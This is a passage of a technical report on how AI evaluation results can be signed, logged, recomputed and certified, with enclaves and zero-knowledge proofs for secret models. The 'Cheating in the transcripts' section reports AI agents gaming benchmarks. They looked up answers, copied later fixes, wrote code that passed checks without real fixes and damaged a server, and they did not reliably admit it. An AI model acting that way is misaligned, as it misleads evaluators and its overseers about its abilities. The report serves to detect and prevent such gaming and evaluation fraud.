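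A stolen key is harder to detect, because a thief can use it to sign a false certificate that passes every signature check. The log helps if readers refuse certificates that aren't in it. The thief then has to add the forgery to the public log, where the laboratory can find an entry it never made. The laboratory can revoke the key from the date of the theft, and readers can still trust certificates with earlier timestamps.

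Using each key for only a short time also limits the damage from a stolen key. Yobitel's *Sigstore-verified envelopes (keyless)* describes 50 benchmark records that the company signed with a key it then destroyed. For later releases, the company uses Sigstore, which issues a short-lived certificate for each signature and ties the certificate to the program that produced the record. To forge a signature, a thief would have to take over that program or the account that controls it.

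A dishonest laboratory can also sign two records of one test, reporting 83% to a regulator and 93% to customers. Both signatures are valid, so neither the regulator nor the customers have reason to suspect anything until they compare records. If both insist on an entry in the same log, anyone who searches for tests of D will find two. The log's operator could also show different versions of the log to different people, which witnesses are meant to detect by comparing roots. Funk (2025), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, asked whether Sigstore depends on one central log. A certifier worried about relying on one log can enter its records in two logs with different operators.

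If readers insist on an outside timestamp, the laboratory can't easily backdate a finished record, but it can still rehearse the test. It could test D in private, write a plan that it knows D will pass, timestamp the plan and then run the test again for the record, and every date would be correct. PRML has no standard way yet to tie a plan to evidence from the run that followed. In his Manifund appeal, Öztürk calls this the main remaining technical gap.

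Selecting the test texts at random can close part of the gap. The laboratory commits to 10,000 texts and registers its plan, and a random number that a public service publishes afterwards determines which 2,000 it uses. The laboratory may still know roughly how well D does on the 10,000, but it can't have picked the 2,000 that suit D. The number must not be known before the laboratory commits. When Alpay and Başaran fixed in advance the random numbers used to check a calculation, an adversary who knew them could corrupt half of the output without being caught.

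### Runs that nobody reports

Signatures and logs are weakest at detecting omitted results. D's developer can commission ten signed tests and publish only the best one. In *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs*, Kamimura (2026) proposes logging the requests that AI systems refuse, and acknowledges the same limit. Outsiders can audit the logged refusals, but they can't use the log to prove that nothing went unlogged.

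Registering runs before they start is the best available way to expose selective publication. If the laboratory registers ten tests of D and publishes one result, readers can see that nine are missing. Registration alone doesn't force anyone to publish, a limit Öztürk notes for his own format in *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs*. The certifier has to add that requirement itself, for example by requiring a result or a reason for stopping within 90 days of each registration.

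Secret registrations again let a developer choose a pass mark after seeing the result. Users of falsify can publish a plan's hash and timestamp without the plan itself, which is useful when the plan is confidential. But D's developer could register ten secret plans with pass marks from 80% to 98%, run the test, and reveal only the highest mark that D reached, so that the developer would seem to have predicted the result. A register should therefore show how many plans each organisation has filed, including secret ones, and require real names so that a developer can't spread its plans over ten accounts. Unregistered tests would still be missing from the register. A certifier can refuse to certify them, but it can't stop a developer from running them and advertising the results.

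Preregistration is gaining support, but practice is far behind. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations. According to Öztürk's appeal, the Evaluation Cards project looked for preregistrations across 635 benchmarks and found none. The project relies on published material, so it could have missed private plans, but readers can't check private plans anyway.

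### Standards and their use so far

A certifier can use the existing file format of in-toto, a framework that began in software security and defines signed statements linking a file's hash to a claim about the file. For its ready-made test result type, the documentation lists fields for the overall result, the configuration, and which tests passed, failed or gave warnings. There is no field for a percentage or for conflicts of interest, so the laboratory would have to define its own type to include them. CoSAI names benchmark scores as one kind of claim that such statements can carry.

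Sigstore supplies the signing certificates and the log. According to Sigstore, large software repositories already use it, including Python's PyPI since November 2024. In AI, people have mostly signed models rather than evaluation results. CoSAI reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has come with a signature. Such a signature helps verify the system version, which is the first field of the laboratory's record, but not the scores.

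SCITT, a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), sets rules for logs of signed statements from many organisations. The IETF published the design in June 2026 as *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues. The design doesn't specifically cover AI evaluation. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust* lists two drafts from autumn 2026 that are closer to that subject, one for PRML plans and one for third-party measurements. Anyone can submit a draft, and the working group has adopted neither.

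AI evaluation sites that mark results as "verified" use the word in different ways. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, gives its badge to evaluations run on its own computing service with Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*). On Evaluation Cards, the checkmark means that an organisation submitted the numbers through its own account (Evaluation Cards' *Get a verified checkmark*). A developer can earn that checkmark with a flattering test of its own model, and neither mark shows that the tester was independent.

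PRML is closer to what a certifier needs. In October 2026 its developers used it to register a test of SynthID-Text, a watermark for machine-written text, and fixed six pass marks before the main run. falsify reports that the watermark met them in 8 of 12 outcomes and failed in 4, and publishes every output. But Öztürk admits that adoption is close to zero. In Manifund's *Independent cryptographic review of PRML* he also says that he wrote all four versions of the software, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. He plans to stop active development unless someone requires, embeds or pays for PRML by 1 February 2027. He moved this deadline from 1 December 2026, and disclosed the change because the project is about fixing criteria in advance.

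One assurance firm has objected to timestamps because its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. A timestamp adds little for a client who trusts the firm, but a court or a rival developer may have no reason to trust it, and a timestamp lets them confirm the plan's date without taking the firm's word.

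## Recomputing a signed result

A timestamp can show that a laboratory wrote down its result by a certain date, but the result may have been wrong from the start. Someone else has to work it out again, and can do so at three levels:

| Level | What the checker needs | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | Saved outputs, labels and counting rules | Wrong sums and undeclared exclusions | Bad grading, invented outputs, wrong labels |
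| Re-grading | Questions, full answers or transcripts, and another grader | Faulty grading, and passes that a system got by cheating | Invented outputs |
| Re-running | The test, and the same version of the system | Invented or altered outputs | Wrong labels, an unsuitable test |

Re-scoring takes minutes. Re-grading takes expert time or a second language model, and re-running everything can cost as much as the original test.

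### Counting the verdicts again

D's developer has released a new version, and the laboratory has tested it on 1,000 new machine-written texts and 1,000 new human ones. The new version flags 930 of the machine-written texts and 20 of the human ones, down from 50 with the old version. The laboratory signs the record as before and publishes all 2,000 verdicts with their labels. It can keep the texts secret because nobody needs them to re-score the results.

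A reader who counts the verdicts finds that D caught 93% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 2% of human ones. If the laboratory had quietly dropped some crashes, the list would have fewer than 2,000 entries. The reader can also calculate how far luck in the choice of texts might have moved each rate. For a rate p measured on n texts, Wilson's formula gives the 95% interval as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

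This gives about 91% to 94% for the catch rate and 1.3% to 3.1% for false alarms. The simpler formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) gives 1.1% to 2.9% for false alarms but is less reliable when errors are this rare.

A flag is less likely to be right where machine-written texts are rarer. If 500 of a university's 10,000 essays (5%) are machine-written, D would flag 465 of them and 190 of the 9,500 human-written ones, so 71% of its 655 flags would be right. That share would be 79% with the false-alarm rate at the low end of its interval and 61% at the high end. Only 49% of the old version's flags would have been right.

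### Grading the answers again

D's verdict either matches the label or doesn't, so its grade is hard to dispute. Grading is harder in tests of AI agents, which may take hundreds of steps to finish a task. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) re-graded τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent serves an airline's customers under a written policy. They gave two language models the transcripts and expected answers, but not the original grades, and asked whether each agent should have passed. The researchers then checked the results by hand.

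The researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including expected answers that broke the airline's own policy. Removing those tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, where the score is the share of tasks that a model can solve five times out of five. Some rise was inevitable, because the researchers began by checking tasks that almost every agent had failed. Their averages imply a score of under 2% on the removed tasks. This approach was also less likely to find faults that let agents pass when they shouldn't. But another team had independently found many of the same problems, so the faults are probably real.

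The second grader can make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one kind of behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task. That is plausible, but a certifier should still report how often the grading model agrees with people who grade a sample. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep the grader's logs as well as those of the system under test. With both sets of logs, a checker can see whether a disputed grade came from the rules or from a grader that misapplied them.

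### Cheating in the transcripts

An agent can also pass a task without doing what the test was meant to measure. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, calls this cheating even if the model broke no written rule, because the score is misleading either way. For *Cheating on AI agent evaluations* (2025), it searched transcripts from its own earlier tests. CAISI gave several language models each transcript, the intended solution and a list of known tricks, and had them rate their confidence that the agent had cheated from 1 to 10. It reported cases with an average of at least 5, and people confirmed every successful one:

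| Test | What the models did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking puzzles | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5 three times, o3 once |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 programming tasks | Read the repair in a newer version of the software | o3 twice |
| SWE-bench Verified | Wrote code that passed the checks without properly fixing the fault | o4-mini on five tasks |
| CVE-Bench, 15 hacking tasks | Caused the required damage without using the intended flaw | Several models, on several tasks |

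The effect was small on SWE-bench Verified, where five of the 498 tasks are worth one percentage point. It could be much larger on CVE-Bench, where each task is worth almost seven points. In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o disabled a server by sending it endless random data. Failed attempts were far more common than successful ones. All 14 models that CAISI checked for this tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none succeeded. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed some cases.

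The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later found attempted cheating in every model it checked, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI checked five models and that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of its runs. The models didn't reliably admit this behaviour when AISI asked about it, so a certifier can't just ask the model instead of reading the transcripts. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them.

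Reading a few transcripts at random is unlikely to catch rare cheating. If a model cheated on five of 498 tasks, a checker who read 50 transcripts would have only a 41% chance of seeing any of them. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest also checking successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that nearly hit a limit, and hard tasks solved by a model that failed easier ones. Choosing transcripts this way helps find problems, but it can't show how common they are.

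CAISI therefore recommends sharing transcripts so outsiders can search them too. Because SWE-bench publishes its logs, users who discovered that agents could find later repairs in a project's history could measure the effect on the leaderboard. If an evaluator has to protect its questions, CAISI suggests that it share transcripts for a representative subset or, failing that, at least disclose its settings and how it looked for cheating. CAISI itself realised from reading other evaluators' transcripts that it had allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified while they had not.

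### Running a sample again

A laboratory that altered D's verdicts before signing them would pass a re-scoring, because its reported score would match the altered verdicts. To catch the changes, the checker has to rerun D, but only on a sample of the texts. Suppose that D caught 910 machine-written texts and the laboratory recorded 20 of its misses as catches. After the laboratory signs the record, the checker picks 300 of the 2,000 texts at random and runs D on them. Each altered verdict has an 85% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 20 are left out is about 0.85²⁰, or 4%, so the checker has about a 96% chance of finding at least one.

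If the laboratory had altered only two verdicts, the probability of detecting the change would be 28%, but the catch rate would move by just 0.2 points. False alarms need more checking because there are few of them. Hiding 10 of the 30 would cut the false-alarm rate from 3% to 2%, and a sample of 300 would miss the change one time in five. The checker can avoid this by running D on all 1,000 human texts.

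These probabilities assume that D always gives the same verdict on the same text. If 2% of its verdicts change between runs, the checker should expect about 6 mismatches in 300 from an honest laboratory and 9 from the dishonest one. Chance could easily produce that difference. A simple classifier will nearly always give the same verdict when rerun on the same machine, but a detector built on a language model may not.

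### Why language models rarely repeat themselves

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally picking each at random from the likely candidates. Testers can set the "temperature" to zero so that the model always picks the most likely token, but the answers still vary.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. If it keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the graphics processors add numbers. Because the batch size depends on how busy the server is, a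 user can send the same question twice and get different answers.

When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it can then change too. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that Thinking Machines sent one request 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens.

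The scores can change too. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size and the number and type of processors across 12 set-ups. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on the mathematics test AIME 2024 varied by up to 9%, and the length of answers by up to 9,000 tokens. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 9% is about three of them. The effect would probably be smaller on a test with thousands of questions.

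Apart from rounding, scores can also differ because the developer updated the model without announcing it, or because the checker used a different prompt or gave the agent different tools. Kirgis and colleagues report that adding missing tools often improves results by more than 10%. The checker therefore needs the exact prompts, tools and settings from the signed record before it can blame the laboratory for a different score.

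### Repeatable runs and their cost

Engineers can make a model repeat itself by fixing the order of the sums whatever the size of the batch. This slows the model down, though the cost has been falling:

- In September 2025, the makers of SGLang, a program for running language models, put the slowdown at 34.35%, against 61.5% for Thinking Machines' original version (LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025)).
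- *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output could slow down everyone else's in the same batch, cutting the server's total output by 56%.
- *CoRun* (2026) keeps answers repeatable by controlling how the server groups requests, and produced 15–324% more output than the fixed-order method.

Most of these methods promise identical answers only on the same type of processor. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* presents ReproFuse, a system that also gives identical results across processor types. *Vosti* (2026) adds that making the arithmetic identical isn't enough if the software that schedules requests and stores earlier results can give the model different inputs.

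A certifier that has the model's files can easily accept a slowdown of a third on 2,000 texts. If it reaches the model over the internet, only the provider can switch on a repeatable mode, and *LLM-42* notes that people mostly use such modes for debugging and verification. Certifiers could ask for one as a condition of certification. If D scores 93% on a lucky run, it will score 93% again on an exact repeat, so the laboratory should still do several runs with different random seeds and report the average.

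### Setting a tolerance in advance

When exact repetition is impossible, the laboratory and the checker should agree on an acceptable difference before the second run. Otherwise the laboratory can explain away any gap, and a hostile checker can call any gap a scandal. They can set the tolerance as follows:

1. Run the system ten times on a practice set as large as the real one, and calculate the standard deviation of the scores, s.
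2. Multiply s by 2.8. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × s, and 95% of differences fall within 1.96 times that.
3. Write the tolerance into the scoring plan, with the number of re-runs and what will happen if the result falls outside it.

If s is 0.5 points, the tolerance is 1.4 points, or 0.6 points if both sides average five runs. A checker who uses 1,000 new machine-written texts instead of the old ones has to allow about 2.2 points for the choice of texts alone.

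The plan should also limit how many individual verdicts may change. If 40 catches became misses and 40 misses became catches, D would still score 93%, but the checker would have good reason to suspect it was running a different system. The limit also makes small frauds harder, since a tolerance of 1.4 points would otherwise let a laboratory alter 14 of the 1,000 machine-written texts.

### Checking which model answered

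The checker may be running a different system. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. The researchers found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three. Of the 24 model connections they tried, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical questions through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that their test supports a suspicion of substitution but can't prove it.

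A certifier can avoid unofficial resellers, but subtler substitutions are hard to spot. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained programs to distinguish a model's text from that of a compressed, cheaper version. The programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model its name doesn't help either, because models can rarely identify their own version and the provider can dictate the answer. A provider could also recognise questions from a famous benchmark and send only those to the genuine model.

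Two newer methods do better. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes one of them, IRIS, which repeatedly asks a model for random numbers. The answers aren't truly random, and their pattern differs from model to model. When a provider sent 30% of requests to a different model, IRIS detected it 85% of the time, and it wrongly flagged honest providers 1.7% of the time. Those figures cover only pairs of models that IRIS could tell apart well. It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, which the researchers attribute to real differences in compression and software. A flag therefore doesn't prove fraud, but it does mean that a score from one provider may not hold at another.

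The other method uses the probabilities that some services return with each token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model connections for more than four months and watched for lasting shifts in the probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI and 34 in models whose files are public. Watching one connection costs about 14 cents a year, but only 23% of the connections on a large marketplace returned the probabilities. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and none of the providers they contacted confirmed or explained a change.

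Monitoring over time suits a certifier well, because it can start on the day of the test. D returns a score for each text, so the laboratory can send it a few secret texts every week and compare the scores with those in the record. If they shift, the laboratory can ask the developer what changed and suspend the certificate until it has tested D again. The developer could learn to recognise the texts and return the old scores, so the laboratory should keep some in reserve. (Stronger evidence of which model ran requires special hardware or cryptographic proofs.)

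### Errors in the answer key

All three levels of recomputation can reproduce a wrong result if the checker uses the same incorrect answer key. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench in February 2026 to test whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that control money on a blockchain. The benchmark contains 120 flaws from 40 security reviews. OpenZeppelin, a company that reviews smart contracts, examined part of the benchmark in March and reported that at least four of the "high severity" flaws could not be exploited (OpenZeppelin, 2026).

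One of the supposed flaws exists only if subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives a huge positive number instead of an error. Older versions of the programming language allowed this, but the version the contract uses stops with an error. An agent therefore loses a point for correctly ignoring the supposed flaw and gains one for repeating the reviewers' mistake. Re-scoring the answers or rerunning the agents would give the same unfair result.

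OpenZeppelin argues that four errors are enough to reorder a leaderboard. If every flaw counts equally, those four errors can change a score by up to 3.3 percentage points, so they can change the order only when the leaders' scores are close. OpenZeppelin didn't check the whole set, so there could be more errors.

OpenZeppelin also has a commercial interest. It sells security reviews, is developing its own AI tools, and ends its article by inviting potential customers to get in touch. In one of the four cases, it is defending a contract that uses its own code. But it gave technical reasons for each case, and any competent programmer can check them by trying the attack, so its interest matters much less than it would for an opinion about, say, how severe a flaw is.

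The same problem could affect D's certificate. Suppose that 10 of the 20 texts labelled human that D flagged were really machine-written, because some contributors had used AI. D's true false-alarm rate would be 10 in 990, or about 1%, but every recount would give 2%. The laboratory should therefore investigate where the flagged texts came from, along with a random sample of the texts labelled human that D passed. Checking only the flagged texts could improve D's score but never lower it, because any machine-written texts that D passed would remain uncounted as misses.

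## Certifying when the model and the test must stay secret

Regrading or rerunning a test requires the texts, the system or both, and sometimes neither side will share what it holds. D's developer may refuse to release D's files because a rival could copy them, and the laboratory wants to keep its 2,000 texts off the developer's servers.

The usual way to keep a test secret is a contract in which the developer promises not to store the test's texts. The developer may well keep its promise, but the testing laboratory can't check, and stored texts can get into training data by accident. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 language models. They know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's files just to keep a test secret.

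Two technologies can produce a certificate while keeping the model and the test secret. One runs the test inside sealed hardware, and the other uses a mathematical proof instead.

### Running a test in a sealed processor

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a processor that keeps data from the machine's owner and can report which code it runs. A secret test of D would go like this:

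1. Sealed memory: when the enclave starts, the chip makes a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. Someone who opened the machine and read the memory would get gibberish. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.
2. Measurement: as the software loads, each layer hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the program that will test D.
3. Attestation: the chip signs these hashes with a key derived from secrets that its maker built into it. The maker publishes certificates for its chips' public keys, so anyone can confirm that a genuine chip made the signature. The signed report is the attestation. It includes a random number from whoever asked for it, so nobody can pass off an old report as new, and a public key that the enclave has just created.
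4. Release of keys: the developer and the laboratory each compare the hashes with those of the program they agreed on. Only if every hash matches do they send D's files and the texts, encrypted so that this enclave alone can open them.
5. The run: the program gives the texts to D and counts the verdicts.
6. Signed output: the chip signs the result together with hashes of D, the texts and the program. The enclave then shuts down.

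A hash is useful in step 4 only if the parties know which program it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore want reproducible builds, in which anyone can compile the public source code and get an identical file. Without reproducible builds, the laboratory knows the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one.

The program must also be safe. If it allows remote logins, an administrator could change it after the attestation, and a badly written or malicious program could copy the texts out. Someone has to read the code and disable such features. This is a problem if D's own program contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out parts of it, provided software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding arrays of numbers, that cannot send data anywhere.

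### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first use of this method on a commercial developer's secret model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the problem to a student seeing the exam questions in advance.

Two evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. These prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

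According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and Google could not see the prompts or the answers. OpenMined is the nonprofit that makes PySyft, the software the two sides used to submit and approve code. The test ran in Google's cloud on an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 graphics chip, both with enclave features. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them outside the enclave, so the hardware protects the answers but provides no evidence that the grades are right.

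The technical report puts the extra computing at less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article and was not measured in the pilot. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles than computing.

They are frank about what the pilot left undone:

- Some of Google's code stayed proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it and the software could not check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
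- The source code of the operating system is open, but outsiders can't rebuild the exact file because each build includes private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

The technical report contains no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not about Gemini. It is still an advance on the 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, because this time both sides had something to lose. The earlier trial ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset.

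### Attestable Audits

The pilot had no step for checking that Google's customers get the model that AVERI tested. A University of Cambridge team had already designed one. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, divide the work into three stages, each in its own enclave:

1. Preparation, which is optional: the enclave compresses the developer's model and signs hashes of the original and the compressed version.
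2. Audit: the enclave runs the test and publishes a signed result in a transparency log.
3. Use: before a customer sends anything, an enclave loads the model and compares its hash with the one in the log. If they differ, it stops. Each answer then comes with a signed link to the audit result.

The design is meant to withstand attackers who intercept messages or control the machine itself, but not those who want to stop the test from running. It assumes that the hardware maker is honest.

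The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and gave Llama 3.1, in its version with 8 billion parameters, 500 prompts from each of three tests: general knowledge (MMLU), summarising, and resistance to toxic requests (ToxicChat). Amazon's enclaves couldn't use graphics chips, so they had to compress the model and run it on ordinary processors:

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics chip, uncompressed model |
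|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (BERT score, higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that a run inside the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as one on ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as one on a graphics chip. The second figure is too low because it compares ordinary processors with a graphics chip, both without an enclave. By their own prices, the enclave run costs about 48 times as much as the graphics chip run. Most of that difference comes from doing without a graphics chip, and they expect a version of the enclave that uses one to cost perhaps five times as much as an ordinary run.

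The enclave did not noticeably change the scores, since the gaps between the first two columns are small enough to be chance. The compressed model did worse on MMLU than the original, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. The optional first stage is therefore risky for a certifier, because it proves that the compressed model came from the original, but customers who use the original need a score for that model.

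### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly and reveals nothing about its secret inputs. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave an early demonstration for AI evaluation. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without talking to the person who made it.) For D, it would work as follows:

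1. The developer publishes a hash of D's weights.
2. Software turns D's calculation into a long list of equations, each covering a small step such as one multiplication.
3. The developer runs D on each text and produces a proof that weights with the published hash satisfy every equation, given this text and this verdict.
4. Anyone can check the proofs with a small public key.

The checker can test all the equations at once. If there are a million, their left-hand sides can serve as the coefficients of one polynomial and their right-hand sides as the coefficients of another. If any equation is false, the polynomials differ, and two different polynomials with a million coefficients each agree at fewer than a million points. A checker who compares them at one point, chosen at random from 2¹²⁴ possibilities, will miss the false equation less than once in 10³¹ tries. The developer has to fix the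 coefficients before learning the point, so the software derives the point from a hash of the coefficients. Random numbers mixed into the proof hide the weights.

The laboratory can publish all 2,000 proofs as they are, but they would reveal D's verdict on every text, which could help a rival train a copy. One more proof can add up the verdicts so that readers see only the score, but someone then has to check the code that adds them up.

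The developer has to run D on the secret texts, so it sees them. If it published the hash of D's weights beforehand, it can't tune D to the texts and still produce valid proofs. But it can tune the next version to them, so the laboratory needs new texts every time. An enclave hides the texts from the developer, so the laboratory can reuse them.

### From a toy model to 400 billion parameters

In 2024 these proofs were far too slow to generate for a real language model. South and colleagues needed about 46 minutes to prove a single output of nanoGPT, a toy model with 250,000 parameters. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it writes, and at that speed 2,000 proofs would have taken 64 days if generated one after another. Checking a proof took under three seconds.

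Proofs have become much faster since then. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, dealt with models the size of GPT-2. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an older system, zkLLM, on a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Two much larger results came in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced one of them, FlashProve, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) compares the other with it in detail.

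| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds on an ordinary processor | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, on one graphics chip | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion, about 16 billion of them active for any one token | About 111 tokens a second, on one graphics chip | Yes |

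The last column matters when a developer wants to keep its model secret. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. At one proof per text, ten tests of D would produce that many proofs.

Proving still takes much longer than running the model. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what a fast server needs to process the same text, and Solberg puts Sable's at 41 to 50 times its own ordinary run. Few companies would accept that overhead for every answer they sell, but a certifier needs proofs only for the test. If D were built on Llama 4 Maverick, proving 2,000 texts at FlashProve's full length of 1,024 tokens each would take one chip about five hours. However, an agent that works through hundreds of steps will soon exceed 1,024 tokens, or even the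 16,384 that Sable has reached, and a proof about the model does not cover the websites and programs the agent uses.

The proofs also apply to a slightly altered version of the model. Rounding can make a language model's answers vary from run to run, so these systems first convert the model to whole numbers. Sable's whole-number version picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's disagrees with the original on 6.8% of tokens in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Test scores change less. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on the two benchmarks that Solberg used. Still, unless the developer sells the whole-number version, the certified model is slightly different from the product.

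Checking only part of the calculation takes less computing. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the calculation for only a sample of a model's layers, and it scaled to a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, though in a single run. Song's system samples the calculation of the model that customers actually use, including its rounding. With the default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computing in every answer and still pass. The check may be enough to catch a company that has swapped its model for a cheaper one, but it is too loose to certify a score.

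### What readers must still trust

| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the texts | The laboratory | The laboratory and the developer |
| Extra cost | Under 5% by NVIDIA's figure; 2.2 times the cost in the Cambridge prototype | Roughly 40 to 90 times the computing |
| Largest model in the trials above | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on one graphics chip | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Chip maker | Readers must trust it | Readers need not trust it |
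| Code reviewers | They must check everything that runs in the enclave | They must check the equations and the proof software |
| Match with the deployed system | Needs an attestation for each customer's session | Needs a proof for the answers that customers get |

If an enclave chip's built-in secrets leak, or its maker misuses its certification keys, an attestation proves nothing. Outsiders also can't inspect the lowest layer of the chip's software. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in enclaves, and makers don't promise protection against every attack. NVIDIA, for example, excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the H100, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. A certifier can refuse attestations from chips with outdated security software, and it can repeat the test on chips from two makers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that with two chips, a false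 result has to get past both, but a flaw in either can leak the model and the texts.

Reviewing the code takes skill and time, and a reader of the certificate usually has to take the reviewers' word for it. A certificate should therefore name them and list any code they could not see, as Trask and colleagues did in their report. Zero-knowledge proofs need reviewers too. Solberg reports that FlashProve's builders proved the security of its protocol with the proof checker Lean, but only tested the programs that carry it out. (Solberg's own system competes with FlashProve, which makes the favourable parts of the comparison more believable, such as the finding that FlashProve is 6 to 11 times faster for its size on models of the same general type.)

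A developer can most easily neglect to show that the deployed model matches the certified one. Companies can already offer some evidence of this match. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a service that Microsoft runs in enclaves, with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions. A customer who checks the attestation against that list, and the list against the certificate, knows that the deployed and certified models are the same.

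South and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs for random challenges, in which a customer demands proof that the certified model produced a particular answer. Suppose D's developer secretly sends one essay in ten to a cheaper detector. If the two detectors' answers always differ, 30 random challenges have a 96% chance of exposing the switch, because the developer can't prove that D produced the cheaper detector's answer. But if customers see only "flagged" or "not flagged", and the cheaper detector agrees with D on 95% of essays, the chance drops to 14%. Challenges work much better when D has to return its exact score.

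### When the assessed company supplies the machine

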